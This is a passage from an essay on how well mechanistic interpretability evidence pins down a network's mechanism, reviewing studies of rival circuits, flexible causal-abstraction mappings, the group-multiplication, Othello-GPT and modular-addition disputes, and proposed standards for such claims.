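Even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't rule out other explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

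Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be. Algorithms for the same function can conflict in their intermediate steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer, but when both inputs are true, "A or B" and "both" are true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are false. They tested each possible match by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

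Stanford had to infer from history that rival theories probably exist, but here anyone can count the rival circuits. If the 85 circuits with perfect scores start out equally probable and at most one is the mechanism, those scores alone cannot raise any circuit's probability above 1/85.

Tiny networks may exaggerate the problem. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail, and networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

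Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want it to help them predict or control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change the network's answers and has found a circuit that lets them. It is less reassuring for an auditor who plans to monitor a circuit, because the network may be using a different one.

### Separate groups of neurons with the same effect

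Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz tested every subset of a small group of neurons. The experiment used two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them with activations from a run on the question's first step alone. This shifted the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one (for example, from "Scar" to "Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

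Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Yavuz identified these separate subsets from the logits and did not check what the models would write.

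The separate subsets are not necessarily rival mechanisms. Suppose six neurons work in the same way, and patching each one reduces the model's preference for "Scar" by 1 point. If "Scar" leads by 2.5 points, patching any three neurons changes the answer, so the six can be split into two separate sets that each change it. If "Scar" leads by 4.5 points, changing the answer takes five neurons, and any two sets of five overlap.

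Yavuz's results fit this picture. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was stronger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. For the 17 cases with separate subsets, the experiment refutes the claim that one particular small set is needed to change the answer. It is compatible with either a single mechanism spread over all 12 neurons or two independent mechanisms.

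### Flexible mappings

The number of explanations that pass also depends on how freely a researcher may match a network to an algorithm. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm correctly describes a network if swapping part of the network's activations between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same result.

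A variable is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activations so that the variable has its own coordinates, swap those coordinates, and transform the result back. They usually use only linear transformations, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough transformation can then identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable from it. Another is that, for every possible output, each layer has activations that produce it, so the transformation can turn a swapped value back into activations that give the required answer. Roughly speaking, the network can match the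 algorithm without carrying it out, because the transformation does so instead.

This also works in practice. On the John and Mary task, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy with language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to allow only linear transformations, but a linear test could miss concepts that models represent non-linearly, and there is evidence that such concepts exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

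Another reply is to fit the same kind of transformation to a network with random weights, as in the dead salmon test. If the match is just as good, high accuracy on the trained network is no evidence for the algorithm. A defender of causal abstraction can also point to the complexity of the transformation. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity required may be evidence of what a model has learned even when accuracy isn't.

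Méloux and colleagues hoped that a stricter use of causal abstraction might reduce the number of valid explanations. Sutter's theorem implies that this can work only with some limit on the transformation.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, 15 from each of five Pythia models. They used one discovery method throughout and varied only the input tokens, from rare to common. Every circuit outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. Yet circuits from the same model could differ greatly. In the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40 percent of their combined edges.

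Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits nevertheless do the same job. When added to the shared core, edges specific to one kind of token helped with the other kinds 81 to 97 percent as much as with their own, while random edges hardly helped at all. If the edges that appeared only with rare tokens were specialised for those tokens, they should have helped mainly with them. The researchers also trained ten small transformers on a task that requires one of two routes, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six had learned separate routes. In those six, edges specific to one route did not help with the other, so the method can detect different mechanisms when they exist.

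In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) instead varied the analysis, using GPT-2 small and the John and Mary task. Mahale combined seven kinds of choice, including the ablation, the metric and the discovery method, with every option taken from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how widely it is distributed, similar to what a company might file under the EU's AI Act. This produced statements for 7,561 of the combinations.

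Two of these combinations, drawn at random, led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28 percent) attributed it to late layers.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, their statements still differed in 27.5 percent of pairs, compared with 42.3 percent for random circuits. When Mahale also removed size from the statement, the figure was 27.1 percent.

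Mahale also concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated. Two circuits matched on whether they got an example right or wrong about 60 percent of the time, which is hardly more than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.015. Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 percent for all but the smallest model, which seems to contradict that score.

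However, the 78 to 93 percent is a raw rate, not corrected for chance agreement. Two circuits with 92 percent accuracy and unrelated mistakes will agree on 85 percent of the examples (0.92² + 0.08²). The circuits from Makou's four larger models had average accuracies of 88 to 96 percent, so they would agree on 79 to 92 percent of examples by chance. That is nearly the range Makou and colleagues observed, so their circuits' mistakes may be as unrelated as those of Mahale's circuits.

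So neither figure is good evidence about mechanisms. High agreement may only reflect high accuracy. A low kappa may come from context distortion, since the replacement values could disrupt two circuits on different examples even if both carry out the same computation. The better evidence in Makou's study is that edges from one circuit help another, and Mahale did not run such a test.

The circuits also differ in quality. In all but the smallest model, each of Makou's circuits recovered at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, out of 32,491. A third of the combinations led to circuits of only 10 edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Such circuits can hardly show that the model has several mechanisms, because they barely perform the task.

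The discovery methods may have contributed to this. Mahale used methods that rank each edge separately by its estimated effect, and the edges they select don't always connect. When Makou and colleagues used one of these methods to find circuits the same size as their own, those circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy in all but the smallest model.

Even "early layers" and "late layers" may describe parts of the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has attention heads in both, so a method that finds only part of it could support either statement. The contradiction could therefore lie in the summaries rather than in the model. Mahale is still right that the statements contradict each other, and a regulator who received both would have good reason to complain.

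A fairer comparison would use only Mahale's circuits that recover at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy, and test whether adding edges from one improves another. If it does, the settings probably select different parts of one mechanism; if not, some settings may select different mechanisms. Some differences would be unsurprising, since changing the ablation changes what the circuit has to do.

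### Choosing among circuits that beat random ones

For each of Makou's five models, 15 circuits beat all 100 of their random controls. Suppose H is the claim that the mechanism consists of exactly the edges in circuit 1. Circuit 1 was bound to pass if H is true, but its pass is also compatible with circuit 2 being the mechanism, and circuit 2 passed too. The test therefore favors neither circuit over the other, which means the Bayes factor between them is 1. If the 15 circuits start out equally probable, the test can't raise the probability of H above 1/15.

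The random circuits test whether any set of this many edges would do, which was never very plausible. Makou's random edges did not have to connect with one another, and scattered edges carry information poorly from input to output. The random circuits that Shi and colleagues used are a better control because they consist of complete paths. But they were still chosen without regard to the task, whereas the serious rivals to circuit 1 are other circuits that somebody found by searching for good ones.

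The same experiments much better support the broader claim that the models copy in roughly the way the standard account of induction describes. Edges that appeared in at least three of Makou's five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model. The core common to all five conditions includes many heads of the kinds in the standard account. This broader claim doesn't require choosing among the 15 circuits, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know exactly which edges to monitor.

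To choose between two circuits that both pass, a researcher needs an experiment whose result depends on which one the model uses. If only circuit 1 contains a certain head, the researcher can patch that head with its output from a text that has a different answer. The model's answer should change if circuit 1 is the mechanism and stay the same if circuit 2 is. If the patch moves the answer only part of the way, the model may be using both circuits.

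## Cases in which a new explanation appeared later

An experiment can distinguish between two explanations only after someone has thought of both. For small networks that combine shuffles, a second explanation appeared after the first had passed all its tests, and a third appeared soon after.

### Networks that combine shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, counting the one that leaves them all in place. Doing one shuffle after another is equivalent to doing a single shuffle, and for every shuffle there is one that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to take two shuffles, a and b, and output the result of doing b and then a, written ab.

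They proposed that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. A representation of a group assigns each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. The sign representation uses a single number for each shuffle, +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is one less than the number of objects the shuffle leaves in place.

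The proposed algorithm has three steps.

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and use the trace as the score for c.

If c is the right answer, undoing c after applying ab puts all five objects back in place, and the trace has its maximum value of 4. If c sends only two of the objects to the same places as ab does, the trace is 1.

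The evidence came mainly from one network, which used the sign and standard representations.

- The traces for these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Using only this part of the scores lowered the loss by 70 percent.
- The input weights could have spread over 120 dimensions but occupied only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix.
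- Of the 128 neurons, 7 dealt only with the sign representation, 119 only with the standard one, and 2 were never active. Chughtai and colleagues could read the matrix for ab from the neurons' activity almost exactly.
- Removing the part of the activity that matched the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Guessing at random would give 4.79. Removing the parts that matched only a or only b made no difference.

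They then found the same pattern in 56 networks, covering seven groups and two architectures.

### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of multiplying signs. But when they plotted the input that a neuron receives from each shuffle, they saw only a few distinct values.

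These values corresponded to cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into sets of the same size. Here, one coset contains the 24 shuffles that move object 5 to position 1, another contains the 24 that move it to position 2, and so on.

In one example of how a neuron can use cosets, the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If b moves object 5 to position p, and a moves whatever is in position q to position 1, the neuron computes the value of q minus the value of p. The result is zero exactly when p and q are the same position, that is, when ab moves object 5 to position 1. The network turns negative sums into zero, so it needs another neuron to compute the value of p minus the value of q. When either neuron is active, the network raises the scores of all the shuffles that do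 *not* move object 5 to position 1. Neurons for the other objects and positions narrow the answer down in the same way.

This explanation accounts for most of the earlier evidence too.

| Evidence from Chughtai and colleagues | What it counts against | Does the coset explanation predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the traces | Memorised answers with no common pattern | Yes. The standard trace is the number of these cosets that ab and c share, minus 1 |
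| Input weights occupy 17 dimensions | A table of 120 unrelated vectors | Mostly. Values that depend only on where an object goes need few dimensions |
| The matrix for ab is readable from the neurons | Neurons that never combine the two shuffles | Yes. Knowing where ab sends each object is enough to work out its matrix |
| Removing the part for ab ruins performance, and removing other parts does not | Generic disruption | Yes. The same part of the activity carries the information about cosets |
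| The pattern recurs in seven groups | A peculiarity of one network | Not in all of them. Addition on a clock with 113 hours has no useful cosets |

The first four results therefore give a Bayes factor close to 1 between matrix multiplication and cosets. The rise in loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55 is overwhelming evidence against generic disruption, but either mechanism would have produced it. The last row favours the matrix explanation as a general theory, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations for shuffles of five objects, where both apply.

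The small number of distinct values does distinguish the two explanations. A neuron that used an arbitrary combination of the 16 matrix entries would usually receive a different input from each of the 120 shuffles. In Stander's networks, most neurons had almost no variation within a coset. Chughtai and colleagues could have made the same plot, but they had no particular reason to.

### The third explanation

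Stander and colleagues also tested their explanation by intervening on the networks. Swapping the weights for the two inputs lowered accuracy from 99.99 percent to 1 percent. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution lowered accuracy to zero, and reversing both left it at 100 percent. Making the neurons output the absolute value of their input reduced the already tiny loss to almost nothing. They considered this a strange result that matrix multiplication would not predict.

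Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add on a clock with 53 hours. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset explanation can't be right for these networks. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. The interventions' success was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although their failure would have counted against it.

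Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier explanations described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In the coset explanation, each neuron may have its own set of five values for the positions, but Wu and colleagues found that in many networks, the neurons for the standard representation share one set. These networks also have a neuron, or several that act as one, for every combination of an object and a final position.

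This is enough to show why the right answer wins. For each object k, let pₖ be the position to which b moves it, and qₖ the position from which a would have to move it for the final result to be c. If v gives the value of each position, the score for c is, up to a constant and a scale,

score(c) = −[max(0, v(q₁) − v(p₁)) + … + max(0, v(q₅) − v(p₅))].

For the right answer, each qₖ equals pₖ, so the score is zero. For a wrong answer, the q's are the same five positions in a different order. The five differences add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the score is negative. The scores of the wrong answers follow the same pattern for every question, so it is enough to check one of the 14,400 questions.

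Wu and colleagues used this to turn their explanation into a guarantee about accuracy.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats its nearest competitor in that network.
3. Calculate the largest difference that the remaining discrepancies in the real network's weights could make to the scores.
4. Count the questions for which the lead is larger than that difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

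Wu and colleagues tried the method on 100 networks, all with an actual accuracy of about 100 percent. The method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The average guarantee was 50.4 percent. They then found that another 45 networks did not fit the explanation, either because the neurons had different sets of values or because some combinations were missing. The 55 that did fit had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent, but 50.4 percent is the fairer figure for the explanation as a whole, because Wu and colleagues looked for the misfits after the method had failed.

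A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because any rival would have to describe nearly the same weights. A low guarantee is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues also derived a guarantee from the coset explanation, and it was zero for every network. But they had to assume the worst case for everything that explanation doesn't specify, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

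Later mathematics supports part of their account. A neuron could combine the 16 matrix entries using any 16 weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that training leads each neuron to a single representation and to weights determined by two short lists of numbers. The proof is for networks that square each neuron's input, which makes the analysis easier. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes a similar result as essentially equivalent to Wu's main claim. That seems too strong, because cosets appear only if some shuffles leave one of the lists unchanged.

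The first paper already contained a clue that the matrix explanation was missing something, though the failed shortcuts gave no hint of it. When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks, the standard representation appeared much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, and they could not explain why. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete mechanism needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other, and the networks had only 128.

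### An internal board for Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves without showing it a board. After the model had trained on 20 million random games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

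The favoured explanation was that the model tracks the board internally. The shortcut was memorising surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations between moves. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This model still chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

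This rules out memorised games, but "surface statistics" could also include rules of thumb that work in new games. Li and colleagues therefore looked for an internal board by training probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for similar probes on a model with random weights. When they edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, the model's predictions shifted toward the moves that were legal on that board. This is much better evidence for an internal board than ruling out memorisation was.

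"Emergent World Representations" reported that simple linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares on an Othello board, and concluded that the model doesn't represent the board in a simple linear form. Later researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. The earlier probes had ruled out only a simple linear representation of disc colour.

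*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models and found further support for the internal board. But a model does not always use the board information it contains. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found this information even in a one-layer model, although only deeper models use it to choose moves.

The explanation of how the model works out the board changed. Researchers who traced this computation found many local rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. The researchers suspected that the model consists largely of such rules but could not exclude a more general algorithm alongside them.

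These rules are compatible with an internal board, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. Yet a large collection of local rules also resembles the "long list of correlations" that the original study was meant to rule out. The model might build its board from something close to surface statistics, a possibility left out by the choice between surface statistics and an internal board. This matters for predicting whether the model will cope with very unusual positions, because a collection of local rules may fail where a general algorithm would not.

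### Two ways to add on a clock

Nanda and Lieberum's explanation of modular addition passed an ablation control and later a version of causal scrubbing. It has also held up in a direct comparison with a rival explanation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of small transformer that add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network in the original study, while the other gave all positions the same fixed attention.

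Both kinds place the numbers around circles, and each circle has its own spacing w. The original algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates. Its score for an answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is highest when c is the right answer. The other algorithm, the Pizza, finds the point halfway between a and b and works out the answer from its direction. It needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Its score is

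Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor arises because the midpoint is closer to the centre when a and b are far apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints lie at the centre, so the Pizza gives the same result for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. A network can largely avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

The network with ordinary attention behaved as the Clock predicts. In the other network, the right answer's score depended strongly on the distance between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, its accuracy fell to zero for certain distances, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

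The Clock is the wrong algorithm here, yet it scored 75 percent, which might look respectable for an explanation of a neural network. Even if a network followed the Pizza exactly, the Clock formula would explain most of the variance in its scores. The extra factor averages 0.64 and has a root mean square of 0.71, so the correlation between the two formulas is about 0.64 / 0.71 = 0.90. Squaring that gives the share of variance explained, about 0.81.

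The original ablations could not have separated the algorithms either, since removing the few circles they depend on would break both. Nanda and Lieberum were right about their own network, but their explanation does not hold for every network trained on the same task. Zhong and colleagues found that the balance between attention and the other layers largely determines which algorithm a network learns. They also found many networks that used neither. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles, and they left the rest largely unexplained.

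*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in the Pizza explanation. Zhong and colleagues had checked all possible inputs to confirm what the MLP computes, but had not explained how it does so. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the network finds the answer where several of these sets overlap. If they are right, a claim about this abstract algorithm would cover both kinds of network, while a claim about how a network adds the angles would cover only one.

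### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The cases in this section were chosen because a new explanation appeared later, so they can't show whether most mechanistic explanations will turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Stanford's examples from the history of science have the same bias. Suppose researchers have published 200 mechanistic explanations. If 5 percent of them later acquired a serious rival, there would be 10 cases to choose from, and if 50 percent did, there would be 100. Someone looking for three examples would find them at either rate.

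Retelling makes the selection bias worse, because a disputed explanation makes a more interesting example than one that three teams checked and confirmed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for better auditing with the dispute over shuffles, a natural choice because it is so clear. All three cases also involve fairly small networks and tasks with known rules, which make it unusually easy for another team to re-examine an explanation.

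Whatever the failure rate, one case is enough to show what a particular kind of evidence can't do. The dispute over shuffles shows that an explanation can be wrong about how a network computes an intermediate result, even when the explanation passes severe ablations and the result can be read from the neurons. These cases also show which observations led people to the missing explanation, unlike the tiny networks in which researchers counted every rival circuit.

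Some of the studies contain proper samples, but of networks rather than explanations. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks before knowing which would fit their explanation, and 45 did not. This is a fair estimate of how often that explanation fails for networks trained that way on shuffles of five objects, but it is little evidence of how often explanations in other papers fail.

To estimate that, researchers would have to choose the explanations without knowing what happened to them later. They could draw 60 at random from all the mechanistic explanations published at certain conferences in, say, 2023 and 2024. They would also have to include explanations that nobody has re-examined. Suppose other teams had re-examined only 40 of the invented set of 200, perhaps because those looked doubtful, and had found a serious rival for 20. The failure rate among the re-examined explanations would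 be 50 percent, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 10 percent, if the other 160 were sound, to 90 percent, if none of them were.

A new team would therefore have to search for rivals to all 60 explanations, with about the same effort for each. Suppose it found a rival for 18 of them, or 30 percent. If tests on networks with known mechanisms showed that the team's search finds 80 percent of existing rivals and never reports one that doesn't exist, the estimated share with a rival would be 0.30 / 0.80, or about 38 percent. With only 60 explanations, the uncertainty from sampling error alone would span roughly 23 to 52 percent.

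The team would also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, and the dispute over shuffles shows how hard this is. McCracken and colleagues say that the coset results refuted the claim that matrix multiplication is universal. Wu and colleagues treat the matrix and coset explanations as partial descriptions of the same networks. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on the matrix explanation in its study of modular multiplication. Readers could therefore record the original explanation as refuted, incomplete or still in use. A better record would list its claims separately: that the networks use representations, that they multiply matrices, and that all networks trained on the task do the same. The first has held up, the second has not, and whether the third holds depends on how much detail "the same" includes.

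## Standards proposed for mechanistic claims

Once a study lists its claims separately, readers can ask what evidence each one needs, and several groups have proposed standards for this. Most would make studies more careful, but the catch-all, C, becomes less probable only if a study gets a result that an unknown mechanism would probably not have produced, or if a search that would probably have found such a mechanism finds none. For example, Eftekharizadeh's specificity formula removes one named rival at a time, while Redwood Research's adversary looks for rivals nobody has named.

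### Stating the assumptions

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually state their identification assumptions, the assumptions under which their data would establish the claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should do the same and proposes five requirements.

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
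2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what would change if it failed, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were wrong.

They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the measure reflects the behaviour of interest.

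Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what must be true for the score to support it, and three more did so in part.

Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Even if the ten had been a random sample, finding no such section would be compatible with up to about 26 percent of all papers having one (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). In a second audit, two coders covered 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated sections. But they read only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could have missed a section on assumptions in the body of a paper. Under a strict rule, 19 papers counted as substituting a score for an assumption, and 26 did under a permissive one.

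The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would produce the same disagreement. They say their case rests on the logic of causal claims rather than on these counts. If so, the poor agreement does little to weaken it.

Disclosure alone does not make C less probable, since a study could meet the fourth requirement by stating what would count against each assumption, without running a new experiment. But the assumption that "these components account for all the causal pathways" nearly denies C, and once a study states it, readers can ask what evidence supports it. They may then assign H a lower probability.

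### Thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher who defines success after seeing the results can usually find some success to report. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, therefore set four numerical thresholds before analysing a 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks three kinds of brackets. McCann explained the network with a specification, an annotated model of what each part computes.

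| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, by KL divergence | Below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Weights, by mean squared error | Below 0.001 | Passed, at zero |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed |

The three passes mean very little. McCann built the specification from the trained network's weights, so the weights were bound to match. The predictions in the last two rows came from integrated gradients, whose result equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. McCann had planned to use a simpler gradient estimate, but across five networks its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. Fixing the threshold in advance did not prevent this change of method. McCann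 discloses all this and calls the passes sanity checks.

The threshold that the network missed was a real test of whether its answers matched the correct ones, but it did not test the mechanism. Any mechanism that gave the correct answers with enough confidence would have passed.

A harder test used the first network to predict the effects of interventions on networks trained from other random starting points. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led McCann to propose that the networks compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation.

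Preset thresholds are useful because they limit the searching and revising that inflate scores. Meeting a threshold is evidence against C only if the explanations in C would probably fail to meet it.

### Axioms for every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires the explanation to match the network at each step as well as in its final answer. It treats both as sequences of steps, t₁, …, tₙ for the network and h₁, …, hₙ for the explanation. A function αᵢ translates the network's activations after step i into features a person can understand, and γᵢ translates features back into activations. Each of the paper's four axioms may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

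- Prefix equivalence: after the first i steps, the translated activations equal the explanation's features.
- Component equivalence: the same holds for step i alone, starting from the network's own activations.
- Prefix replaceability: putting the explanation's first i steps in place of the network's does not change the output.
- Component replaceability: putting only the explanation's step i in place of the network's does not change the output.

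In symbols, the first axiom is

P( αᵢ(tᵢ(…t₁(x))) = hᵢ(…h₁(α₀(x))) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The prefix axioms are needed because errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 82 percent of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original evidence for Nanda and Lieberum's account of modular addition resembled the two component axioms but included nothing like the prefix axioms.

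The axioms are easy to check by running test inputs and counting violations. If 300 inputs produce none, ε is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, at least for inputs of that kind. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to modular addition and to a small transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. According to their explanation, the transformer's early layers parse the formula's clauses and its later layers evaluate the formula under different combinations of true and false for the five variables.

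Satisfying these axioms is stronger evidence against C than a high faithfulness score is, because a mechanism that reaches the same answers through different intermediate results should violate the equivalence axioms, even if nobody has thought of that mechanism.

The weak point is α, which the researcher chooses separately for each explanation. A flexible enough α could compute the intermediate result itself, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible mappings suggests. Even a simple α can find a result that the network produces in some other way, as happened with the matrices in the dispute over shuffles. Palumbo and colleagues themselves consider the axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient. It would also help to write down a rival explanation, fit an equally simple α for it, and see whether that explanation passes too.

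### Auditing after publication

Sorting out the dispute over shuffles took three papers, and many smaller criticisms never become papers. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and partial results about published explanations at any time. Recurring lessons would become guidelines, which the community could revise. Software would trace the assumptions and experiments behind each claim, and if someone showed an assumption to be false, it would mark down the claims that relied on it. Reviewers would build public portfolios, as programmers do on GitHub, to give them a reason to do this work. The platform would need many active users, which Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered.

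The example guidelines mostly address known mistakes, such as failing to run a method on a random network. The platform could do more against C, because it could get more people to look for rival explanations.

But an absence of criticism, like any failed search for rivals, means little unless people have looked hard. So the platform should record who searched and how, including those who found nothing. Tracing assumptions is less helpful here because software can trace only stated assumptions.

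### Tests on known mechanisms

Researchers can also test the method that produced an explanation by applying it to networks whose mechanisms they already know. Shi and colleagues did this with compiled programs, and Chanin with artificial features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the same test to circuit tracing, a method for drawing a graph of the computation behind a model's answer.

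This standard would require a study to report how often its method had correctly explained such networks. Suppose a method is applied to 100 of them, 60 of its explanations pass every check, and 45 of those are correct. For a similar network, an explanation that passes then has about a 0.75 probability of being correct, with a sampling range of roughly 0.63 to 0.84. The remaining 0.25 covers every way the explanation could be wrong, including alternatives that nobody had considered. None of the other proposals gives a number for C.

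However, the 0.25 figure may not carry over to large language models. People can build or fully understand a network only if they can describe its mechanism, so explanations they would never think of are probably rarer in the test networks than in language models. The figure is therefore better treated as a minimum.

### Three views of what an explanation is for

How strict a standard should be depends on what people want from an explanation. On the strictest view, an explanation must be unique, because researchers do not yet understand a network if two incompatible explanations of it pass every test. Lin and Liu come close to this view by holding that data identify a claim only if, given the assumptions, the data rule out every alternative.

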